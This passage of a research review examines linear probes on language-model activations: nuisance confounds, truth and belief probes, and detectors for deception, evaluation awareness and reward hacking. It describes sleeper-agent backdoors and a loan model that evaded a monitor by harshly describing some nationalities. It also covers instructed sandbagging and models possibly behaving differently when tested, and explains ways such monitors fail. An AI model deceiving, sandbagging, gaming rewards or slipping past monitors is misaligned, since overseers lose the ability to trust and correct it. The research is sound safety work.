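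The two Amazon settings support this explanation. In ordinary reviews, first-person language is about equally common in negative and positive ones (66% and 68%), while negation is much more common in negative ones (64% and 30%). If the probes had picked up these natural associations, they should have been more sensitive to negation. But after training at $\rho = 0.9$, competitive probes had a median sensitivity of 0.12 to 0.17 to first-person language and only 0.05 to 0.06 to negation. A language model that writes its coercive examples in the first person could create the same problem in a synthetic training set.

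With $\rho = 0.5$, the systematic effect mostly disappeared. Near-best probes had sensitivities within 0.08 of zero for biographies and Amazon reviews, and between 0.02 and 0.28 for restaurant reviews on Qwen. However, accuracy appeared to get worse. The best AUROC on restaurant reviews fell from 0.966 to 0.924, so a user who compared only these two numbers would choose the more contaminated probe. AUROC fell because Klein tested each probe at its own training correlation, and opinions of the food no longer helped to predict opinions of the service.

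Even with balanced data, a probe can respond to the nuisance if the model represents target and nuisance in similar directions. If these directions, $u$ and $v$, have length 1 and a cosine of $c$, the difference in means has a sensitivity of $c$ to the nuisance even at $\rho = 0.5$. For service and food, Klein measured cosines of 0.65 to 0.83. Logistic regression can cancel much of this overlap, which helps explain why the best probes did better than these cosines suggest. But individual edits on Qwen still moved scores by a median of 0.25 of the class gap. Some edits raised scores and others lowered them, so the average shift was smaller.

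A user can balance the data by sampling equal numbers of texts from the four combinations of target and nuisance. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) balances many attributes at once, using sets of code that differ only in the role of a target. For example, the word "for" starts a loop in one set and appears inside a comment or a name in another. The surrounding code has the same mix of features in both sets, though individual examples needn't match. The equivalent for coercion would be to use threatening words in both classes, with half of the examples quoting a threat or joking about one.

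### Erasing the nuisance, or choosing a better probe

If balancing the data is impractical, another option is to remove the nuisance from the activations. For a nuisance direction $v$ of length 1, erasure replaces each activation $x$ with

$$x' = x - (v^\top x)\,v,$$

which has no component along $v$. If the target direction has a cosine of 0.8 with $v$, erasure shortens it to $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ of its length, so some of the signal goes too.

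*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe may use correlated features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Suppose the first coordinate belongs to the concept and the second to a correlated attribute. Positive examples lie at $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, and negative examples at $(-1,-1)$ and $(-3,1)$. The direction $(1,0)$ separates them perfectly, with the nearest points at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The direction $(1,1)$ also separates them perfectly, at a distance of 1.41. A probe that maximises this distance gives both coordinates equal weight, so it would misclassify a positive example at $(1,-2)$.

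Kumar and colleagues studied a method that trains a probe for an unwanted concept, erases the direction the probe finds, and repeats. They applied it to classifiers that didn't use the concept, so erasing the concept should have changed nothing. But the probes also relied on features of the main task, so the method removed those too. In a synthetic test, accuracy on the main task eventually fell to chance.

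Klein avoided this by comparing texts with and without the nuisance within each target class. The target is the same on both sides, so on average it contributes nothing to the erased direction. At $\rho = 0.9$ on Qwen, erasing before logistic regression reduced sensitivity to gender from 0.22 to 0.07, and to first-person language from 0.17 to 0.07, with equivalent AUROC. Sensitivity to food fell from 0.83 to 0.34. The remaining sensitivity may be partly due to estimation noise, since only about 100 of the 2,000 training texts fell into each group in which target and nuisance disagreed.

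Those disagreements are also useful for choosing among existing probes. For coercion, they would be harmless texts that mention money, which are hard negatives, and coercive texts that don't. Klein calculated each probe's AUROC on only such disagreements in the development data, then chose the probe with the highest value. This requires labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. The table compares this method with the usual one, which chooses the probe with the highest overall AUROC, again at $\rho = 0.9$.

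| Target and nuisance | Sensitivity, usual choice (Qwen / Gemma) | Chosen on disagreements | Chosen on disagreements, erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.11 |
| Occupation, gender | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Sentiment, negation | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Sentiment, first person | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.04 |

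The average drop in test AUROC was at most 0.012 without erased probes and 0.007 with them. These figures may overstate the loss in performance, because the test data had the same correlation as the training data, so relying on the nuisance raised AUROC. On toxic comments, choosing an erased probe this way lowered AUROC more, by about 0.035.

However, a high AUROC on disagreements doesn't prove that a score is a good measure. The score $T + 0.5N$ has an AUROC of 1 on them, because a positive without the nuisance scores 1 and a negative with it scores 0.5. The score $-N$ also has an AUROC of 1, even though it ignores the target. Measuring how far the nuisance moves the score still requires edits.

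### When the prompt is the nuisance

The wording of the training prompts can matter as much as their subject. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studies probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually build these probes as a difference in means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, combined them into 36 pairs and put the same tasks in all of them.

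When Noël kept the wording and changed the tasks, the resulting directions were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. When the wording changed, the cosine averaged only 0.37. The wording could also reverse a conclusion. With 21 of the pairs, larger models appeared more aware of being tested across four sizes of Qwen2.5, but with 15 they appeared less aware. Two published studies had disagreed on this point.

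Noël calculated how reliably such scores compare models. With $k$ wordings and $n$ sets of tasks, the reliability is

$$R = \frac{V}{V + \dfrac{W}{k} + \dfrac{Q}{n} + \dfrac{E}{kn}}.$$

Here $V$ is the variance due to real differences between models, $W$ and $Q$ are the variance from models responding differently to different wordings and different tasks, respectively, and $E is the remaining variance. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. With one wording and one set of tasks, the reliability was 0.018 out of 1. Unlimited tasks would raise it to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

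If the real differences between models are as large as published results imply, a fair comparison needs about nine wordings. These estimates come from only four models. The figures varied on two other model families, but wording mattered more than tasks in all of them.

Format was also a confound in the test data, where the "testing" examples were multiple-choice questions and the "ordinary use" examples were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also applied the idea of a control task by randomly reversing the contrasts used to build one published study's directions. The resulting meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. As Noël points out, this doesn't mean that models can't recognise a test, but the published scores are weak evidence that they do.

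As a precaution, a user who builds a detector for their own construct can generate the training examples with several different prompts. They can then fit a separate probe on each prompt's examples and check whether the probes agree on new texts.

### Predicting activations from labels

An ordinary probe predicts a label from activations. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reversed this with an encoding probe, which predicts activations from labels. With a target and a single nuisance, it would fit

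$$x \approx aT + bN + c,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are vectors. Because both labels are in the equation, $a$ estimates what the target adds when the nuisance stays the same. In the simple model above, it recovers $u$ even at $\rho = 0.9$, while the difference in means gives $u + 0.8v$. To measure a label's contribution, one removes it, refits the equation and sees how much more of the variation in activations goes unexplained.

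Shen and colleagues removed features from the representations of BERT, an early language model, to study whether it represents grammar or only words that tend to go with particular grammatical roles. Removing the word features hurt prediction more, but removing only the grammar features also hurt it, so the grammar features contributed something that the word features didn't.

A label that is easy to decode may contribute little to the activations. In wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with only 70.3%, but the speech sound explained more of the activations than the speaker's identity did.

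The same regression can quickly check a detector. If the detector's score is about $aT + bN + c$, with $a$ and $b$ now single numbers, then $b/a$ estimates its nuisance sensitivity without any edited texts. For $T + 0.5N$, the ratio is 0.5. But the estimate can be wrong if a relevant label is missing. If texts that mention money are also more formal, and formality isn't in the equation, the regression may attribute the effect of formality to money. Shen and colleagues note the same limitation, and add that a set of features can appear more important because it is larger or more detailed.

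### Nuisances nobody has named

All these checks cover only nuisances that somebody has thought of. Klein's two tests on Amazon reviews don't show whether the probes also respond to a review's length or the type of product. A coercion probe could pass a test on money and still respond to formality, legal vocabulary or the gender of the person making the demand. Balancing the data for one nuisance won't necessarily balance it for another.

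Users can start adding nuisances to the list by training a classifier on word counts, since its most heavily weighted words often point to a nuisance. In Noël's data, "choice" indicated a test and "write" indicated ordinary use. Users can find more candidates in the exclusions in the construct's definition and in the false alarms a detector raises on ordinary conversations. Combining training data from several sources also reduces the chance that an unnoticed quirk of one source will separate the classes.

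Some candidate attributes may turn out to be part of the construct. As Messick observes, skill in communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a broader construct that includes communication. Likewise, a threat from an employer may be more coercive than the same threat from a stranger, so a coercion score that rises when the speaker becomes an employer may be correct. The definition has to specify whether such an attribute counts before anyone can decide whether the probe has failed. Other attributes, such as negation, are hard to change separately. Two language models reread a sample of the accepted negation edits and judged 12% to 22% of them to be flawed, often because the opinion had become weaker or stronger.

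The study concludes that AUROC is an unreliable guide to whether a probe ignores a particular nuisance, and that probes come to rely on a nuisance when their training data links it to the target. Klein describes this conclusion as narrower than "probes are invalid". The experiments covered only linear probes on two fairly small models, and many of those probes were barely sensitive to the nuisance after balanced training.

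Some nuisance sensitivity may also be acceptable, depending on the use. If coercion and mentions of money continue to occur together, a detector that scores $T + 0.5N$ can still find coercive conversations for a person to review. But it would be a misleading measure of whether coercion increased after a company began offering financial advice, because more mentions of money would raise the average score even if coercion stayed the same.

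## Can a probe detect what the model itself believes or intends?

Belief, intent and awareness of being tested are the hardest constructs to detect because the text may not reveal them. A lie and an honest mistake can consist of the same words, so rereading a message may not show whether the model believed it, though it can help people judge whether the message is coercive. People can label what a model read, what it wrote and what instructions it had. A probe trained on such labels to detect belief or intent may detect only what the labels record.

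Asking a model what it believes doesn't solve the problem. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) points out that models often state falsehoods with confidence, and that a model probably doesn't consult its internal state when asked about its beliefs, because it only has to produce an answer that fits its training.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

An obvious approach is to train a probe to separate true statements from false ones, then treat its output as the model's belief. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell tried this in 2023 with simple claims about topics like cities, animals and companies. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta. Probes trained on other topics classified statements about scientific facts with 81–83% accuracy. On negated versions of these statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit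 the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%.

If "not" had no effect on a probe's output, the probe would misclassify a negated statement whenever it classified the original correctly, so its accuracy on negated statements would be about 18%. The word apparently had some effect on these probes, but not enough. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–60%.

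More negated examples would probably help, as Levinstein and Herrmann concede. Their deeper objection is that probes must be trained on statements whose truth people agree on. In such data, "true" almost always coincides with "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by scientists", so a probe for either of those properties would score as well as a probe for truth. The statements that could separate these properties are often too disputed to label with confidence.

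Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly might not track belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his answers. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are the opposite of what he believes. In practice, a model is more likely to be wrong only some of the time. If it has false beliefs about 10% of the training statements, a perfect belief detector would match only 90% of the truth labels, and training would favour any direction that matched 95% over it.

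Contrast-consistent search, a method by Collin Burns and colleagues, avoids truth labels. It takes a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$ and trains a probe $p$ to minimise

$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

The first term of the loss is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if one of them is close to 0. But a probe that outputs 1 for every statement without "not" and 0 for every statement with it has a loss of zero, even though half of its answers are wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann's probe did almost exactly this. At the last layer, its output averaged 0.968 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55%. They had tried to remove the difference between the two groups by normalising each group's activations, as the original method prescribes.

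A better normalisation might fix that, but many properties besides truth are logically consistent. For example, the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it isn't both, is always 1.

### What would count as a belief?

In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four requirements. A representation can meet each one to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

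| Requirement | What it asks | Why it isn't enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects the model should know | Other properties coincide with truth on any data people can label |
| Coherence | Rewording a statement leaves the result unchanged, and negating it reverses the result | Many properties besides truth are coherent |
| Uniformity | One method of decoding works across subjects | A nuisance may also be common to all the subjects |
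| Use | The model relies on the representation, in the way it would rely on a belief, to produce its output | The model's overall method is unknown, so it's hard to say what the right use would look like |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though people have false beliefs too. Their reason is that beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if they help explain its success, and true beliefs do that. Philosophers interpreting an unknown language similarly start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Uniformity is a more practical requirement. If a model tracked truth differently for every subject, it might still have beliefs, but nobody could decode them on a new subject.

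Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives a more general account of when a model represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

A successful probe is enough to establish the first condition. Let $Z$ be the property and $h$ the activation. The information that $h$ carries about $Z$ is

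$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \;\ge\; H(Z) - \text{the probe's average loss},$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ beforehand and $H(Z \mid h)$ is what remains once $h$ is known. A balanced yes-or-no property has one bit of uncertainty, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits on new texts shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits. This says nothing about whether the model uses them.

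The third condition allows for mistakes. Harding's example is a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. A probe for beliefs needs to detect what the model believes even when that belief is false, but training on truth labels discourages this.

### The case for treating such states as detectable

Levinstein and Herrmann reject some critics' argument that a language model can't have beliefs because all it does is predict the next token. They say the argument confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and they came to track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth could similarly help a model predict text, but experiments are needed to find out whether models do this.

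Some experiments are encouraging. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a 2024 report, describes around 1,500 probes trained on 18 datasets, using eight methods and ten layers of Llama-2-13B. It scores each probe's accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset as a percentage of the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. In the middle and later layers, 36% of probes scored over 80%, and the best averaged 92.8%. These scores can overstate how well a probe generalises, since a coin toss would score 80% if the best probe's accuracy were 62.5%. But most of the probes that generalised well also passed a test meant to show that they detected more than how likely a statement was.

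One of the researchers behind some of those datasets gave stronger evidence in a comment. Among negated statements such as "The city of Beijing is not in China", the true ones tend to be less probable as text than the false ones, with correlations of −0.63 and −0.89 in two datasets. Truth probes on Llama-2-70B still often worked on these statements, so Levinstein and Herrmann's probes may have failed on negation partly because of their model and training data. But nobody in the discussion had a good way to separate what the model believes from what people would call true.

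Two more studies support talking about models' beliefs. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied the four requirements directly. Large models did well on accuracy, and changing activations along the probe's direction reliably changed their behaviour. Training the probe on diverse data gave directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) worked from outputs instead, and found that an inferred belief predicts outputs better in more capable models.

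The best evidence that a probe can detect intent comes from the "sleeper agents" described at the start. A probe predicted their bad behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. Anthropic took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the probe couldn't have relied on flaws in the code. The method found nothing in the same base model without sleeper training. The hope is that a model acting deceptively can hardly avoid representing deception internally, even if its output looks innocent.

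However, the meaning of the question used to build the probe mattered less than one might expect. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger, each with an obvious true answer, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, the activations varied mainly by whether a coding prompt would trigger the bad behaviour, so many directions could separate the prompts that would from those that wouldn't. Anthropic suggests that this may be a side effect of how it trained the behaviour into the model.

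### The parts of deception

A lie, in the usual sense, is a false statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to mislead. Deception is broader, because true statements can also mislead. A car seller who is asked about accidents might hide one by truthfully answering, "I've never had any trouble with it." Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false, which even a perfect detector of false statements would miss.

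Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. They argue that the main obstacle to detecting it is a shortage of examples that anyone can label with confidence. The usual sources of examples each provide labels for something slightly different.

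| Source of positive examples | What the label records | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | The model had an instruction to deceive | It is following instructions, and the user knows the answer is false |
| Role play | A character in the scenario deceives someone | The model is writing fiction |
| Answers under pressure | The answer contradicts one the model gave elsewhere | The new context changed what the model believes |
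| Trained-in triggers | The trigger was present and the bad behaviour followed | The model has a learned reflex |

The last explanation comes from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. Only the bluff is strategic in Smith and colleagues' sense. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play, is somewhere in between. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, the second is more likely.

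Smith and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or just acquired a habit of describing those applicants more harshly. The summaries look the same either way, so it's unclear whether a deception detector should flag them.

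Researchers can test what a model believes or intends by changing its situation, as with the sceptical owner. They could, for example, tell the loan model that the monitor is switched off. If it then mentioned nationality openly, that would suggest that its behaviour depends on what it believes the monitor knows. Each such label requires a small experiment, so collecting thousands would be slow.

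Smith and colleagues doubt that the available shortcuts are enough. One is to detect statements the model believes are false and ignore intent, but this still requires knowing its beliefs. Another is to take labels from the model's written reasoning. They consider this sound for the models of 2025 but not necessarily for later ones, whose written reasoning might not include their plans. Training a model to deceive again raises the question of whether the deception is just a reflex. One could also collect naturally occurring deception, or train the detector on simple cases and hope that it generalises to strategic ones. It might, but testing this requires some strategic cases with reliable labels.

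### Asking for the belief first

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) partly addresses the problem of determining what a model believes. Each example contains a proposition, the correct answer, a prompt that pressures the model to lie, and a separate prompt that elicits its belief. The model's statement under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the elicited belief, regardless of the correct answer.

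Suppose we ask a model a yes-or-no question twice, once plainly and once under pressure, and the correct answer is yes. If the model answers no both times, it is mistaken but honest. If it answers yes when asked plainly and no under pressure, it has lied. It has also lied if it answers no when asked plainly and yes under pressure, even though its answer under pressure is true. A dataset that only compared answers with the facts would mislabel the honest mistake as a lie and the true answer given under pressure as honest.

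The method works only if the plain answer reflects something stable. The researchers therefore checked whether models answered related questions consistently, which is a behavioural version of the coherence requirement. Larger models passed these checks more often.

A model that expresses a belief consistently outside the pressured conversation may not hold that belief inside it. Smith and colleagues show that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what the model believes, in which case an apparent lie would be honest. For example, if a system prompt told a company's assistant that a product fault had never existed, the assistant might believe it. They also note that MASK was designed to measure how often a model lies overall. Researchers have since used it to label individual answers as deceptive, which requires each label to be more reliable.

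### One deception probe or many?

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained what became the standard deception probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and tests how far it can be improved. As in Bajwa and Poesio's training pairs, the two examples in each pair have the same assistant reply and differ only in the instruction. The reply is a factual statement, and the system prompt asks the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. A logistic regression is trained to tell from the activations which prompt preceded the reply. Activations from the last five tokens of the reply are left out, so the part used may end at "The blue whale is the", before the word that makes the statement true or false.

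The original probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests of behaviors such as concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. It also flagged some completely honest replies, and later work found that it often flagged fiction and role play.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different prompts, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and no other factor accounted for more than 3%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompt accounted for 71.0%. They then wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The table gives AUROCs for some of them.

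| Test data | Default prompts | Best of the 16 types |
|---|---|---|
| A game in which the model has to convince someone | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The right-hand column is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset using that dataset's own labels. When they used a small validation set to choose a single probe for all ten datasets, the mean was only 0.721. The choice of probe within a dataset was fairly stable. The best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

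A score of 0.374 means the default probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose job is to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. The default probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest the probe may respond when the model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie, which would mean it detects something close to stepping out of character.

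They conclude that these probes detect deceptive intent, and that organisations should train a separate probe for each type of deception they worry about. The second conclusion has some support. On new synthetic data, the probe trained for a given type ranked among the top three for that type in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and beat the default probe in 12. But many probes' scores were highly correlated, so the 16 probes are probably only a handful of different detectors. Like the training data, the synthetic data also came from telling a model to deceive.

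The claim about intent is weaker. Natarajan and colleagues reason that changing the prompt changes the intent, while changing the facts changes only the content. But changing the prompt also changes its wording, and Noël's experiments on evaluation awareness showed that wording alone can greatly change a probe's direction. Probes trained directly on each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so a linear probe could separate honest from deceptive answers in those activations almost perfectly, though it may have used cues specific to each dataset.

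### Being tested, or reading something that looks like a test

Developers would like to know whether a model can tell that it is being tested, since it might behave better than usual if it can. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues trained probes for this on Llama-3.3-70B. They used six sets of contrasting examples and took the difference in means at each of 80 layers. In the set they ended up using, the model is asked whether it is aware that it is being evaluated, and the two versions differ only in whether the assistant picks "Yes" or "No".

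That probe had an AUROC of 0.816 at telling test prompts from deployment prompts. Classifiers based on prompt length or special characters scored below 0.6, and a random direction scored 0.517. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe detects meaningful features of evaluation awareness. However, they chose the best layer on the same data, which somewhat inflates the score. Their comparisons also don't rule out that the probe relies on word choice, which was enough to separate tests from ordinary use in Noël's data.

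The labels only record where each prompt came from. A model could represent "this looks like an exam question" without representing "someone is examining me", and the probe would score equally well. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that the probe could classify real users' maths questions as tests.

This affects their most striking result. The probe classified 94% of prompts in one deception test and 100% in another as test-like, which they take as a sign that models may recognize these tests as tests. The result could equally mean that the prompts are formatted like tests. The percentages also depend on a threshold set on different data. Rewriting real user requests in exam format, and exam questions in the style of real requests, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

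### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task, for example by exploiting a bug in the grader. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50–96% of runs across three leading open models and three agent benchmarks. Goodfire's broad label covers copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem, but also recognising an evaluation or reasoning about hidden tests, which an honest programmer might do too.

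Goodfire looked for an internal signal by taking a difference in means on simple synthetic examples of code. The labels came from how the examples were written, so nobody had to judge what a model was thinking. Goodfire then trained probes, and reports that they catch cases that monitors of the models' written reasoning miss and that they generalise well beyond their training data.

To check what the direction means, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activate it most. One describes computer makers who design machines to be fast only during speed tests. Another is about an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information in an almost invisible signal. Since the training examples were code, these passages are good evidence that the direction represents the general idea of gaming a measure.

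These results are weaker evidence that models know when they are cheating. In both passages, someone or something else is cheating, so the direction can be active when a model is only reading about cheating. The probe might flag an agent that reports a hack in a colleague's code as well as the colleague who wrote it. Such false alarms may be tolerable when the goal is to catch hacks during training, but testing whether models know they are cheating requires comparing an agent that is cheating with one that is only discussing it.

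### Representing a thing and doing it

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, studied an extreme case, in which a model represents a concept because it has to avoid it. For instance, a model might be told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people told not to think about a white bear found it hard not to.

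In one experiment, researchers trained probes for 17 categories of concept on Llama-3.1-8B, with hard negatives, and discarded every response in which the model mentioned a concept the prompt had forbidden. Probes using the last token's activation had an average AUROC of 0.86. At layer 3, their output was 0.278 higher on average when the prompt forbade the concept than when it didn't raise it. With activations averaged over all tokens, the largest difference was 0.632, at layer 1.

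Much of the larger figure may come from the forbidden word appearing in the instruction, since the first layer has done little processing. But the effect also appeared when the instruction described the concept without naming it. So a coercion probe could give a high score to a model that is following an instruction not to coerce anyone.

Choosing the right layer and token may reduce this problem. At the last token, the signal from a forbidden concept peaked in roughly the first four layers and then faded, while the signal from a concept the model was supposed to discuss stayed high. A user who wants to detect what a model is doing could therefore read the last token at a later layer, and add hard negatives to the training data in which the model is told to avoid the concept and does so.

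### Changing the direction and watching the behaviour

The probes discussed so far only read activations. A causal test changes the activations by adding or erasing the probe's direction. If the model's behaviour then changes in the expected way, that is evidence that the model was using the information the probe detects.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested truth directions by asking a model whether a statement was true, shifting its activations from the "true" side to the "false" side, and measuring how the probabilities of answering "True" and "False" changed. That may only show that the direction controls which of the two words the model outputs. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more demanding test, in which the answer depends on the belief but the question isn't about it. For example, the experimenter asks a model what to take out in the rain and pushes its activation for "umbrellas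 help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was apparently using the direction as one would use a belief.

A successful intervention can still leave a probe's label in doubt. Suppose $t$ is 1 if a model treats a statement as true and −1 if not, and $r$ is 1 if people would expect to hear the statement and −1 if not. In the test data, $t$ and $r$ always agree, so the difference in means is $(2,2)$. One model affirms a statement when $t$ is positive, and another when $r$ is positive. Subtracting $(2,2)$ moves a statement from $(1,1)$ to $(-1,-1)$, so both models switch from affirming it to denying it, although only the first was using a belief. Statements on which $t$ and $r$ differ would distinguish the models, but finding them requires already knowing what the model treats as true. Common misconceptions are reasonable candidates,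 at least for a well-informed model.

Harding requires the intervention to make every plausible probe for the property less certain, since nobody knows which decoding method the later layers use, and to preserve information about other properties. The second requirement is hard to meet. Kumar and colleagues found that erasing a probe's direction can damage features outside its concept, so worse behaviour afterwards might be due to that damage.

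Nguyen and colleagues' steering experiment shows why controls matter. They told Llama-3.3-70B to underperform on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which reduced its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then tried to restore it by steering, and measured

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - 15.6}{58.6 - 15.6}.$$

Steering with the evaluation-awareness probe recovered less than 5%. The best sparse autoencoder features, mostly ones related to deception, testing or multiple-choice answers, recovered up to 25%. But a feature for Japanese emoticons, included as an unrelated control, recovered 21.8%.

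Guessing explains these numbers better than restored honesty does. The questions have four options, so random answers would be about 25% accurate and would recover $(25 - 15.6)/43 \approx 22\%$ of the lost accuracy. Any steering that disrupted the model's effort to choose wrong answers could therefore produce a recovery of this size. Adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in deployment recovered 83%, bringing accuracy to about 51%, far above chance.

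The model may have had a representation of being tested even though steering with the probe didn't restore its accuracy. It was underperforming because of an instruction, so its performance may not have depended on that representation. The steering may also have been too weak, or the model may have encoded the same information along other directions that the researchers didn't steer.
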